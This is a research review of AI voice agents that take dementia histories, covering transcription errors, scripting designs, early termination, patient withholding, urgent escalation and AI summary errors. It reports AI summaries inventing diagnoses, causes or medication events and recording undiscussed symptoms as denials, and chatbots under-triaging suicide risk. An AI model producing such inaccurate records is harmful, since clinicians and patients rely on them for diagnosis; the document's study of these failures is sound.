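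Two clinicians reviewed 298 faulty transcriptions of patients' remarks, taken from 21 real cataract calls and 21 mock general-practice consultations, and judged whether each error would change their understanding of the patient's condition. In one mock consultation, the doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "not throat" and confirmed the swollen lips, but the software wrote "not so". Only 12% of the words were wrong, but the clinicians rated the error as significant because a closing throat is an emergency and the patient's denial was missing from the transcript. In another case, the software wrote "sitting fine" instead of "feeling fine", and the meaning was still clear even though a third of the words were wrong.

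Across the whole set, word error rate was only weakly related to the clinicians' ratings (a Kendall's tau of 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The researchers also built an automated judge, a language model that rates the harm done by each error, which matched the clinicians' agreed rating in 90% of 50 test cases. The judge needs a correct transcript to compare with the faulty one, so it can help a clinic choose speech recognition software but cannot catch a lost "not" during a live interview.

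Word error rates are still the best available guide to which speakers are likely to lose the most information. Cohn and colleagues tested two versions of Whisper, the recogniser that the Emory agent uses, on 83 American older adults reading commands to a voice assistant. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, recorded 208 German speakers at nine memory clinics doing tasks that included retelling a short story from memory. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, averaging results from four commercial recognisers.

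| Speakers | Task or software | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitively normal older adults | Reading commands, Whisper | about 12% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | Same | about 14% |
| Dementia | Same | 32% |
| Cognitively normal older adults | Retelling a story in German, Whisper | 10.8% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | Same | 17.7% |
| Dementia | Same | 25.2% |
| Caucasian American | Average of four commercial recognisers | 15% |
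| African American | Same | 20% |
| Yakama | Same | 21% |
| ChicanX | Same | 23% |

Mild cognitive impairment made no clear difference to error rates when the Americans read commands. However, German speakers with mild impairment had higher error rates than healthy speakers when reading a story aloud (8.2% against 5.0%) and when retelling it (25.2% against 10.8%). Retelling is closer to what an AI interviewer asks of a patient. At these rates, a 40-word answer would contain about ten wrong words for a speaker with mild impairment and about four for a healthy speaker. Error rates did not always rise with severity, and when the German speakers named animals, the group with mild impairment had a higher error rate than the group with dementia.

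In the American study, quiet speech and an unsteady voice were associated with more transcription errors. The larger of the two Whisper models made fewer errors, and the improvement was greatest for people with dementia.

Error rates for speakers of different accents and ethnicities also depend heavily on the software. Amazon's recogniser made fewer errors with the group it handled worst (13%, for ChicanX speakers) than Apple's did with the group it handled best (14%, for Caucasian Americans). A clinic might therefore reduce errors for everyone by switching products and still serve some groups less well than others. Even with Amazon's recogniser, the error rate for ChicanX speakers was nearly twice the rate for Caucasian Americans.

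Speech recognition makes persistently more errors with non-native accents, according to research cited in *Beyond WER* (2026). The paper also cites findings that Whisper gets only 56% of disfluent words right and that language learners use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers. A missing "um" rarely matters to a medical history, but it can hide that the person struggled to answer. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that when clinical speech mixes languages, recognition makes many errors in words that matter for the task, even when overall accuracy looks acceptable.

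Speech recognition is also less reliable on short replies. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) describes earlier research in which recognition was much worse on telephone and video conversations than on read speech, with especially high error rates for sounds and words such as "mmm" and "okay". This is a concern for the telephone version that the Emory team plans, because a wife may answer only "mm-hm" when the agent asks whether her husband sees things that are not there.

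These disadvantages can also coincide. An 80-year-old with dementia may speak quietly, in her second language, over a poor telephone line. *Voice Agents* found little evidence on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, so it is unknown how far the errors add up. A patient with hearing loss may also mishear the question. The Emory study was held only in English and included only people who could hear well enough to take part, so it provides little evidence about the patients whom a voice interview would probably serve worst.

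The effect of education on speech recognition is also poorly studied. Cohn and colleagues found no effect, but only two of their 83 speakers had no education beyond high school.

No study has yet measured how many dementia symptoms are missed because of word errors. Emory staff checked the transcripts before scoring them, but during the interview the agent had to choose each question based on the uncorrected transcript. If it misheard a "yes" as a "no", it could skip the follow-up questions, and correcting the transcript later would not recover the answers. The published sensitivity therefore already reflects some of the information lost to mishearing, but a clinic that scores uncorrected transcripts should expect to lose more.

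### Following the script

The agent can lose track of where it is in the interview even when it recognizes every word. The Emory team supplied the topic scripts either all at once or one at a time, and the two arrangements caused different problems.

| | All scripts at once | One script at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 78.7% (67.5% to 86.9%) | 87.6% (78.1% to 93.3%) |
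| Core symptoms left ambiguous (median) | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Core symptoms not discussed (median) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Interview length (median) | 39 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Agent's turns (average) | 49 | 66 |

When the model had all the scripts at once, it tended to rush and often asked several questions in one turn, sometimes on unrelated topics. For example, it asked one participant whether the answer about changes in empathy was still no, then immediately asked about being more open to scams. A single "no" could have answered either question. This agent touched on most topics but seldom went beyond the script.

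The agent with one script at a time usually asked one question per turn and followed up vague answers. For example, when a participant was unclear about how long a problem had lasted, it asked again and mentioned slower walking and trouble with buttons as examples. It was also better at repairing misunderstandings. When one participant objected to a question about driving because they had already discussed it, the agent agreed and recalled the incidents the participant had described. The agent with all the scripts more often continued without addressing the misunderstanding.

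The weakness of the one-at-a-time design was that the model had to produce a specific phrase to receive its next script. If it failed to do so, it stayed on the same topic, and one interview went on so long that the participant gave up. If it produced the phrase too often, it skipped several topics. The missed topics tended to come late in the script.

These observations depend partly on another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which labelled every turn the agent took. Two people checked its labels on five interviews. On whether the agent had misunderstood someone, they agreed with the model for more than 90% of turns, but high agreement was easy to reach because misunderstandings were so rare. Corrected for chance, agreement was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though the two people agreed with each other no better. The repair comparison is therefore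 more tentative than the figures for interview length.

The higher sensitivity of the one-at-a-time design also overstates its advantage, because sensitivity excludes symptoms that the agent never discussed, and this agent skipped more of them. If both agents skip present symptoms as often as absent ones, and the medians in the table are close to the averages, the one-at-a-time agent has about a 72% chance (0.818 × 0.876) of raising a present symptom and recording it correctly. The chance for the agent with all the scripts is also about 72% (0.917 × 0.787).

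If ambiguous answers are counted as misses, the one-at-a-time agent regains a small lead, at roughly 65% to 60%. These are crude estimates from a small number of patients, and the confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap. The differences in ambiguity (p = 0.064) and in undiscussed symptoms (p = 0.165) could also be due to chance. On this evidence, the one-at-a-time agent takes an extra 23 minutes of the patient's time for a small and uncertain gain.

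### Ending the interview

Eleven of the 30 Emory interviews ended early. Two patients stopped because their interviews had taken too long, more than an hour each. Staff stopped two others so the patients could get to their clinic appointments. In the remaining seven, the agent ended the session after mistaking something in the conversation for a request to stop.

Seven out of 30 is 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 41%. This could happen if a patient ends a long answer about her sleep with "I think that's everything" and the agent takes it as a goodbye. A human interviewer would usually ask the next question.

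When an interview ends early, it misses whole topics, and because the script follows an order, these tend to be the same topics each time. If the questions about sleep and hallucinations came last, the shortened interviews would miss some of the best clues to Lewy body dementia. Asking such questions early would limit the loss, as would having the agent confirm that the patient wants to stop.

Delays make interviews more likely to end early. One participant reported that the system locked up twice and was slow at other times, which tried their patience. The longer design is at a disadvantage here too, because half of its interviews ran longer than 62 minutes, and two patients wanted to stop after about an hour.

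### The proposed fixes

Researchers have proposed a remedy for most of these losses, but few have tested one with dementia patients.

| Fix | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer silence before replying | Unfinished answers | In use at Emory, with no comparison of different waits |
| Limit on turns per topic | Agent stuck on a topic | Proposed by the Emory team, not tested |
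| Limit on consecutive topic changes | Skipped topics | Proposed by the Emory team, not tested |
| Combining the two ways of supplying scripts | Shallow or incomplete coverage | Planned by the Emory team |
| Stronger instruction to resume after an interruption | Abandoned content | Tested on cataract advice, with almost no benefit |
| Checklist of unfinished items | Abandoned or skipped content | Proposed in the interruption study, not tested |
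| Larger speech recognition model | Mishearing | Fewer errors, especially for people with dementia |
| Recogniser adapted to the speaker | Mishearing | Works for other kinds of atypical speech, proposed for dementia |
| Carer corrects the transcript later | Mishearing | Proposed for home voice assistants, not tested |
| Reading answers back | Mishearing and misunderstanding | No controlled test in dementia interviews |

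Explicit instructions to resume after an interruption barely reduced omissions. In that test, the agent was explaining light sensitivity after surgery, including when to seek help, when the patient interrupted with a different question. Under the ordinary prompt, all four models left out required advice in all 30 trials. With the explicit instructions, three still failed in all 10 trials, and Gemini failed in nine. Giving advice is a different task from taking a history, but the result is a reason not to rely on a better-worded prompt.

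Some indirect evidence supports having the agent read answers back. The Emory agent was instructed to avoid repeating what people said, presumably to save time. Yet the researchers noticed that participants often began by speaking slowly and over-articulating, then talked more naturally after the agent briefly summarised or clarified their answers.

Checking also appears to help in a commercial system. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) describe patient calls made by their company, Hippocratic AI. They argue that many apparent reasoning errors begin as mishearing, such as a wrong drug name or a background voice mistaken for the patient's. Their main model alone failed at clarification and recovery 7.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the full system, in which other models check its work. The error rate for recognising medical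 speech was 7.3% in both cases, so the extra models improved recovery from mistakes but not speech recognition. These figures come from the vendor and do not concern dementia.

Reading a summary back works only if the listener notices the mistake. Cohn and colleagues warn that people with cognitive impairment may miss errors, and that several rounds of correction add to their mental load. They would rather let a carer compare the transcript with the recording later, provided the patient controls access to it. A patient who has forgotten what she said two minutes ago may well agree with an incorrect summary, and her agreement would make the error look more trustworthy. Read-back seems better suited to LUMEN, which questions a relative. Harrison and colleagues used synthetic dialogues in the project's latest evaluation, so it cannot show whether read-back would help.

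The checklist looks like the most promising untested idea. An interrupted question, a skipped topic and a premature goodbye all leave a required item open, so a program that tracked open items could return to them before ending the interview. The interruption study proposes keeping this list separate from the language model's prompt, which does not reliably record what the patient cut off. The system would still need a way to decide when an item is complete, and it could easily accept a vague answer such as "I'm a restless sleeper, I suppose."

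## What people withhold, and what happens when they disclose a danger

An AI interviewer can ask a clear question, transcribe the reply perfectly and still record something untrue. Some patients do not know they have changed. Others have forgotten the episodes that would show it, or remember them and keep quiet because they fear the consequences. Relatives can correct much of this, but they may not want to do so in front of the patient. Occasionally someone mentions a danger that cannot wait for the appointment, and a person who can act on it needs to know sooner.

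### Patients who do not know what they have lost

Anosognosia is a lack of awareness of one's own impairments caused by brain disease. A patient who has it is not lying when she says her memory is fine. Estimates of its prevalence in Alzheimer's dementia range from 20% to 80%, according to *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias*, probably because researchers used different methods and studied people at different stages. It can appear as early as mild cognitive impairment and generally worsens as dementia progresses.

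A patient can be more aware of decline in one ability than in another. A woman who talks frankly about her memory may still be wrong about her temper or her driving, so an interviewer cannot use one answer to decide how far to trust the rest. Clinicians can also watch how the patient behaves. At the memory clinic in *The utility of simple questions to evaluate cognitive impairment*, staff seated the companion beside or behind the patient and noted whether the patient turned round for help. The Emory agent would miss this because it works from text alone.

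Patients also leave things out because they forget them. A patient may accept that her memory is poor but be unable to recall the afternoon she got lost on the way home. When the agent asks for an example, she can't give one, and her problem looks milder in the transcript than it is.

*The Undoing of a Diagnosis* (Qian and Chen, 2025) compared older Americans' answers in a national survey with their Medicare claims. Of those whose claims contained a dementia diagnosis, 41% did not report having dementia. Among people who answered the survey for themselves, 66% did not report it, compared with 52% for depression and 17% for arthritis. Anosognosia cannot explain all of this, because the rate of non-reporting was above 80% when symptoms had probably not yet begun. Some people may never have learned of the diagnosis, and others may have been ashamed of it.

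### How far the patient and the informant disagree

Researchers often measure awareness by giving the patient and an informant the same questionnaire and comparing their answers. *Awareness of the condition in people living with dementia* reviews a study of 58 people in which the gap between the answers widened as impairment worsened, and patients played down difficulties that their carers described. People with mild cognitive impairment tended to report more difficulty than their carers did, though this could have been due to chance. A clinic therefore cannot assume that patients always understate their problems.

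The patient's own account still has some value. *Examining the role of participant and study partner report* compared how well complaints from participants and their study partners predicted later dementia in 1,097 older adults living in the community. A high level of complaints from the study partner was associated with 2.52 times the risk, and a high level from the participant with 2.03 times.

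Disagreement between a person's account and an informant's can also be informative. Three studies reviewed in *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment* found that people who described their abilities more favorably than their informants did were more likely to progress to dementia, though other studies in the review found no link between awareness and progression. The possible link is a good reason to keep the two accounts separate, since they can't be compared once they are merged into one history.

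In the community study, 38% of participants had no informant to supply the other account. Calculated from the study's counts, the share was 46% among Black participants and 35% among White participants, so a service that depends on informants would work less often for Black patients. Even when a patient has an informant, the informant's account may not be recorded. A UK audit cited in *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* found an informant history in the records of only a third of people classified as having dementia.

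Twelve of the 30 Emory participants came without an informant. These twelve could all live independently, so they were probably less impaired than the rest, but nobody was there to contradict a mistaken "no". LUMEN avoids that problem by questioning only the informant, so it cannot help a patient who has none. An informant also cannot report experiences that the patient has told nobody about, such as a hallucination or a wish to die.

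When a patient arrived alone at the rural memory clinic in *Clinical Correlates of Awareness for Balance, Function, and Memory*, staff telephoned someone who knew the patient well. An AI interviewer could make that call if the patient agrees. Some patients will refuse, and *Communicating mild cognitive impairment diagnoses with and without amyloid imaging* recommends respecting that choice while explaining that it limits the diagnosis. The record should then show that nobody has corroborated the patient's denials, because "no problems with money" is much weaker evidence from a man who lives alone than from one whose daughter has confirmed it.

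### Fear of losing a licence

Other patients know about a problem and choose not to mention it. They may fear being moved to a care home or losing control of their money. Driving is the best-studied example because a diagnosis can have legal consequences. *Driving and dementia* explains that British patients must tell the licensing agency when they are diagnosed with dementia. Four American states require clinicians to report the diagnosis.

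Primary care doctors in states with mandatory reporting had a 12.4% likelihood of underdiagnosing dementia, compared with 7.7% in states without a reporting rule, according to McKnight's *Mandatory dementia reporting from clinicians to DMV may backfire, study says*. The researchers suggested that patients may resist cognitive testing if they know the doctor must report the result, according to MDedge's *Mandatory DMV Reporting Tied to Dementia Underdiagnosis*. However, the study measured doctors' diagnoses, not patients' honesty, and doctors have their own reasons to avoid the subject. In surveys reviewed in *Consultations on driving in people with cognitive impairment in primary care*, 43 to 48% of primary care doctors said possible damage to their relationship with the patient was a barrier to assessing fitness to drive. Some patients did change doctors afterwards.

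Some people can still drive safely after a diagnosis. *The Older Driver with Cognitive Impairment* cites a study in which 85% of people with very mild Alzheimer's disease and 76% of those with mild disease passed a road test. An AI interviewer could explain this before asking about driving, which might make some patients more candid, but it could not honestly promise that their answers would have no consequences.

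### What relatives held back at Emory

Breithaupt and colleagues noticed that informants, who sat beside the patient during the agent's interview, sometimes went along with the patient's account even when they seemed to disagree, or withheld corrections to avoid conflict. They often gave the conflicting information to the specialist later. Patients took nearly three turns for each informant turn with the agent, compared with 1.5 with clinicians.

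The ratio is weaker evidence of withholding than it looks. The agent was instructed always to speak directly to the patient but to accept answers from either person, so the design probably produced some of the shift. Informants also spoke longer per turn. Multiplying each speaker's average number of turns by their average turn length gives a rough word count.

| Interviewer | Words from the patient | Words from the informant |
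| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | about 1,070 | about 1,030 |
| Agent, all scripts at once | about 1,510 | about 620 |
| Agent, one script at a time | about 2,270 | about 900 |

Informants said almost as much to the agent that had one script at a time as they did to the specialist. The balance between patients and informants changed mainly because patients said twice as much. Informants said much less to the agent that had all the scripts at once, but that agent tended to rush everyone.

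The informants' own accounts are better evidence. Some told the researchers that they had not wanted to upset their relative during an interview that nobody would use for care. With the clinician, they felt they had to speak up because the diagnosis depended on it.

This makes the finding hard to apply to a working clinic. Specialists also usually see the patient and informant together, so the patient's presence cannot fully explain why informants were franker with the doctor. Part of the difference arose because the families knew the agent's interview was only for research. If a clinic used the agent's record for diagnosis, relatives might be as frank with the agent as with the doctor, or they might still save the painful part for a doctor, who can raise it tactfully.

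### Separate interviews and conflicting accounts

The Emory team's planned telephone agent will interview the patient and informant separately, which clinics rarely have time to do. A wife could describe her husband's accusations without him hearing, and he could mention something he has hidden from her.

Separate interviews will probably produce more contradictions. Suppose a man says he pays the bills, and his wife says she took over after he paid the same one three times. A summary that says only "manages own finances" or "needs help with finances" leaves out one of their accounts. The Emory team wants to find a way to present such conflicts "without privileging one voice over another", and proposes that future summaries include a note on them.

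Printing both statements side by side, with each speaker's name, would avoid choosing between them, though they do not always deserve equal weight. The wife's account is more specific, and anosognosia is a reason to doubt her husband's. But she could also be mistaken, especially if she is exhausted, or she may want control of the money. To judge between them, the clinician needs to know how often she sees him, what she witnessed herself and what she heard from others. An AI interviewer could ask about all of this, which would be more useful than calculating which person to believe.

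Private interviews also raise a confidentiality problem. If a clinician tells a patient, "Your wife says you see people in the garden," the patient learns what she said when he was out of the room. The program should therefore tell each person at the start who will see their answers, even though some people will then say less.

### Speaking more freely to a machine

Some people find it easier to confide in software. One Emory participant liked "not having the pressure of answering questions with a person". In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), people who kept a diary with a language model said they shared more than they would normally be comfortable telling others, including the death of a relative, mainly because the system did not seem to judge them. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) said they were at least as comfortable discussing subjects such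 as crime and personal finances with an AI interviewer as with a human one. No one in the first round of that survey preferred the AI, and only six people in the second round did.

The effect is unlikely to be universal. *LLMs for health* (2026) found that people who had never used an AI chatbot were less willing to disclose health information to one, and many memory clinic patients may never have used one. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* describes research suggesting that distrust of algorithms can outweigh the comfort of not being judged when the stakes are high, as in health care.

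Apart from the Emory participant's remark, none of this evidence comes from people being assessed for cognitive impairment, and most of it concerns what people said they would disclose or how comfortable they felt. It is most relevant to what people withhold out of embarrassment. A man may find it easier to tell a machine about incontinence or a lost sex drive, but a machine cannot help him report a change he has not noticed. It also does little for a patient worried about losing his licence, since his doctor will read the transcript. People who used the diary felt safe partly because they decided what happened next.

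### Disclosures that cannot wait

Escalation means passing an urgent disclosure to a person who can act on it in time. Someone who is thinking about suicide and saving up tablets needs help immediately. So does someone who has become confused over a day or two, because this may be delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and thinking that an infection or a medicine can cause. Relatives can easily mistake delirium for worsening dementia. A decline over a few weeks or a near miss in the car can often wait until the next day, but not for an appointment three months away.

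Abuse is harder to handle. A patient is unlikely to mention that her son hits her if he is sitting beside her as the informant. A telephone interview at home may not be private either, and if she does disclose the abuse and the clinic rings the house, her son may answer.

The Emory team relied on review after the interview, with a team member checking each transcript within 24 hours for safety concerns such as suicidal or homicidal thoughts. Participants were told during consent, and by the agent, that no clinician would read the transcript immediately. The team found nothing that needed immediate clinical intervention, but with only 30 interviews, the true rate of such concerns could still be about one in ten. Breithaupt and colleagues also caution that the result may not apply to ordinary care, since participants knew the interview was only for research.

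One conversation shows why a clinic needs more than one level of urgency. A participant described recent driving incidents involving a tyre on an expressway and a post at a petrol station. The reviewers did not classify any transcript as an emergency, and they may well have been right. But if such a patient's appointment were months away, someone should still ask about the driving before then.

A 24-hour review would be too slow for the patient with the tablets, and possibly for the one with delirium. The alternative is live monitoring. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a text-based medical interviewer, with 100 adults who had urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. A doctor watched every conversation by screen-sharing and could stop it for any of four reasons: a risk of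 harm to the patient or others, serious distress related to the AI, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient to end the session. None of the doctors needed to stop a conversation.

This does not show that AMIE can handle an emergency. Clinic staff had already determined that the patients did not need emergency care, and the researchers excluded anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. Live supervision also occupies a doctor for the whole conversation, so it would use up much of the time an AI interviewer is supposed to save.

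### False alarms and missed emergencies

Software could monitor the conversation instead and alert staff. Breithaupt and colleagues think real use would require this but warn about excessive false alarms. Emergencies are probably rare in memory clinic interviews, so many alerts would be false even if the software were accurate. If 10 of every 1,000 interviews contained an emergency, software that caught nine and wrongly flagged 5% of the other interviews would produce about 50 false alarms, and only about one alert in seven would be real. A stricter setting that wrongly flagged 1% would cut the false alarms to about ten, but it might catch only six emergencies.

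False alarms take up staff time and can make patients less open. A man who says he is "sick to death of forms" and then gets a call about suicide may be more guarded in his next interview. A missed emergency can be fatal, so a clinic should accept many false alarms, but it must have someone on duty to answer them. Without someone on duty, an alert sent at nine in the evening would bring help no sooner than a review the next morning.

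The best evidence on how language models judge urgency in older people comes from written questions. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 90 questions, a third of them describing emergencies, to three consumer chatbots in July 2026. Two psychiatrists, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, compared the advice with standards agreed in advance. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the standard required, and over-triage means recommending more.

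| Result | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) | Gemini (3.5 Flash) | Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| Over-triage, all questions | 7 of 90 (7.8%) | 8 of 90 (8.9%) | 10 of 90 (11.1%) |
| Major safety errors, all questions | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 9 of 90 (10.0%) | 15 of 90 (16.7%) |
| Major change in urgency when asked again | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |

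The over-triage figures look lower than they should because a model cannot over-triage a question that already calls for the most urgent response. Among the other 60 questions, the rates are 12% to 17%. Doubao had the most under-triage and over-triage errors, although the differences in over-triage could be due to chance. A clinic may therefore be able to reduce missed emergencies without more false alarms by choosing a better model, whereas changing the threshold on the same model reduces one type of error by increasing the other.

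The most common major error was failing to recognise suicide risk or respond to it strongly enough. Some answers also failed to consider delirium. Of the 15 questions about cognitive impairment, delirium and telling similar conditions apart, one chatbot answered ten acceptably, another nine and a third seven. Even when the chatbots recognised an emergency, they often left out practical steps. In the 14 emergencies that a caregiver described, ChatGPT recommended immediate help in 93% of answers but advised continuous supervision in only 79%. For Doubao, the figures were 71% and 43%.

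These rates do not transfer directly to a memory clinic. Each question already contained the warning signs, and the researchers allowed no follow-up questions. An AI interviewer would have to draw those signs out of a forgetful patient through conversation, which is harder than recognising an emergency in a written question. But it could alert a clinician, whereas the chatbots had to advise the public, and alerting is easier than writing a complete crisis plan.

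### Dangers that nobody asks about

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) tested whole interviews in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. The researchers, mostly from Google, trained a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by having it interview simulated psychiatric patients and rewarding good interviews. They then compared the trained model with the original.

In one test, 32 psychiatrists played the patients in 60 pairs of text conversations, and 15 other psychiatrists scored the transcripts. The trained model scored higher in 46 pairs, but its conversations had a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the untrained model. The other tests used simulated patients and an automated judge. They included 127 ordinary intake interviews and 256 cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as a patient hiding a crisis behind a harmless complaint.

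| Failure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omitted at least one critical question (127 intakes) | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| Missed a warning sign of acute harm (256 difficult cases) | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Under-triaged an acute danger (256 difficult cases) | 30.5% | 12.9% |

The 60.6% failure rate is less alarming than it sounds, because an interview failed if it missed any one item on a checklist of critical topics, many of which were unrelated to immediate danger. The 12.9% (33 of 256 cases) is more worrying, though the cases were much harder than typical patients would be.

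Unlike a memory clinic, the study had no real patients or informants, and people typed their answers. Many of the difficult cases involved deliberate concealment, while a patient with dementia may be unaware of the danger or forget to mention it. Psychiatrists playing patients may describe symptoms more neatly than a confused person would. The trained model's interviews with simulated patients took a median of only 16 turns, and the automated judge scored them higher than the model's interviews with the psychiatrists, so testing on simulated patients alone would have made the model look better.

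The study's explanation of the remaining failures does apply to memory clinics. Software that checks a model's output can block a dangerous sentence, such as advice to stop a medicine, but it can't detect that the model failed to ask a question, because there is no text to check. The same applies to an alert that searches for mentions of suicide, and to a person who reads the transcript the next morning. If nobody raised the subject, a transcript that mentions no danger is weak evidence that the patient is safe.

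Schmidgall and colleagues therefore propose a checklist, separate from the model, that prevents the interview from ending until the model has asked every mandatory safety question. They also recommend a live monitor to look for warning signs the model has not followed up, and a clinician to verify the record when it arrives. They did not test these safeguards.

A memory clinic's mandatory questions would have to cover more than the symptoms used for diagnosis. The 21 core symptoms in the Emory study include depression but not suicidal thoughts or abuse, so an interviewer could cover all 21 without asking about either.

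## Misclassification: from transcript to summary to diagnosis

Misclassification occurs when a clinician or a program assigns the wrong diagnostic category based on the record, such as Alzheimer's disease when the patient has Lewy body dementia. It can happen even when no symptom was missed, because a clinician who knows every symptom can still weigh them badly. Nor does a missed symptom always cause misclassification. A record that omits a fourth example of forgetfulness will probably still lead to the right diagnosis, but omitting certain other symptoms leads almost directly to the wrong one.

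### How a lost symptom changes the diagnosis

Suppose the man who shouts and kicks in his sleep also regularly sees a cat that is not there. The 2017 international consensus criteria list four core clinical features of Lewy body dementia: fluctuating alertness, recurrent visual hallucinations, REM sleep behaviour disorder, and the slowness, stiffness or tremor of parkinsonism. A patient with dementia and two of these features has "probable" Lewy body dementia. With only one, and no supporting scan or sleep study, the diagnosis is "possible". If the record includes neither the shouting and kicking nor the cat, it describes an older man whose memory and thinking are gradually failing, which is also how Alzheimer's disease usually looks.

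The Emory figures give a rough idea of how often this could happen. If an interview has an 83.5% chance of capturing each of the two symptoms, the record will include both 70% of the time, only one 28% of the time, and neither 3% of the time. With the stricter figure of 65%, it will include neither 12% of the time. These estimates assume that the two symptoms are missed independently and that the average capture rate applies to both. The Emory study was too small to confirm either assumption.

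If a record omits that the patient's wife has taken over the bills, dementia can look like mild cognitive impairment. In frontotemporal dementia, personality often changes before memory fails, so a record that lists both symptoms but reverses their order could suggest Alzheimer's disease.

### What a summary can do to a history

A clinician with the full transcript can still find details that a summary leaves out, but a clinician with only the summary can't. Summaries can go wrong in three main ways. They can omit something the person said. They can include a statement that nothing in the conversation supports, which AI researchers call a hallucination, a confusing term here because hallucinations can also be a symptom of dementia. They can also report that the person denied something that was never discussed, which is also an invention but looks like a routine negative finding.

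Many fabricated details in AI summaries are plausible inferences. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026), doctors checked a model's summaries of phone calls about heart attacks. When a caller mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis, the model added a diagnosis that would connect the two, though nobody on the call had made it. Several times, it also recorded a medicine as given when the caller had said only that it was ready or being considered.

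A model can also invent a cause. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care* (2025) describes a summary that attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening control, when the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug. In a memory clinic, a summary might similarly say that a man "stopped driving because of memory problems" when he stopped because of his eyesight. That would wrongly record a loss of daily function due to memory problems.

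The study of heart attack calls also found that 2 of 31 summaries had events in the wrong order. A model has far more chances to confuse the sequence when a relative describes six years of decline, with digressions, than in a call about a heart attack, which covers a few hours.

Summaries can also attribute facts to the wrong person. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI scribe that recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026) surveyed 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, and 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. The Emory agent interviews couples together, so summaries of its transcripts would carry the same risk.

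Summaries often repeat errors made earlier in the process. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two AI scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its note, including eight of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words. The other repeated 12, including all ten of those. Speech recognition software has a similar role to the interpreter in an AI interview, so a summary written from a faulty transcript will probably repeat the errors.

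### How often summaries contain errors

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. To improve the prompts for their own note-writing product, the researchers tried 18 versions on the same 25 mock consultations. Taylor and colleagues studied real visits at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors volunteered to use a scribe and rated some of its drafts before correcting them.

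| | Asgari and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes checked | 450, from 25 mock general-practice consultations | 356, from real clinic visits |
| Software | GPT-4 | A commercial AI scribe |
| Who checked | Two doctors, with a senior doctor settling disagreements | The doctor who saw the patient |
| Omissions | 3.45% of transcript sentences | In 18% of notes |
| Inventions | 1.47% of note sentences | In 11.5% of notes |
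| Serious errors | 286 omissions and 84 inventions in total | In 5.3% of notes |

The percentages in the two columns differ mainly because they measure different things. A note has many sentences, so a low error rate per sentence can still mean frequent errors per note. In the mock consultations, serious inventions (those that could change diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them) averaged about one for every five notes, and serious omissions about two for every three. The 3.45% is also a share of everything said in the consultation, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain, so the share of medically useful statements that went missing must be higher.

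In the mock consultations, serious omissions were most common in the account of the patient's current problems, and serious inventions in the treatment plan. A summary of a dementia interview would be almost all history, with no plan, so it might have fewer inventions than an ordinary clinic note but just as many omissions. One omission at Davis was a discussion of home safety and assisted living, which would also matter to a memory clinic.

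The prompt strongly affects how many serious errors the model makes. Across one series of prompts, serious omissions fell from 61 to none in 25 notes. But having the model extract a list of separate facts before writing the note raised serious inventions from 4 to 25 and serious omissions from 24 to 47. A developer building a structured dementia summary could easily make this mistake, because extracting facts first seems sensible, and could miss it without testing.

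GPT-4 is an old model, and the Davis scribe dates from 2024. Current models probably make fewer errors, but these two studies can't establish how many fewer. Estimated error rates also vary widely with the task and how errors are counted. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) cites rates of invented content between 1.47% and 61.6%, and describes a review of 30 studies of medical summaries in which only one study analysed possible harm to patients.

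Human-written notes also contain mistakes, with an average of one error and four omissions per note in earlier research that Asgari and colleagues cite. In the comparison of general-practice summaries, clinicians gave the AI version a higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases, often because it left out less. A fair test of an AI dementia summary would therefore compare it with the letter a nurse or doctor writes after the same interview. None of these studies involved a dementia history.

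### When "not discussed" becomes "denied"

If nobody asked the man about his dreams, an accurate summary includes that fact. The phrase "no sleep disturbance" implies that somebody checked, so the clinician has less reason to ask.

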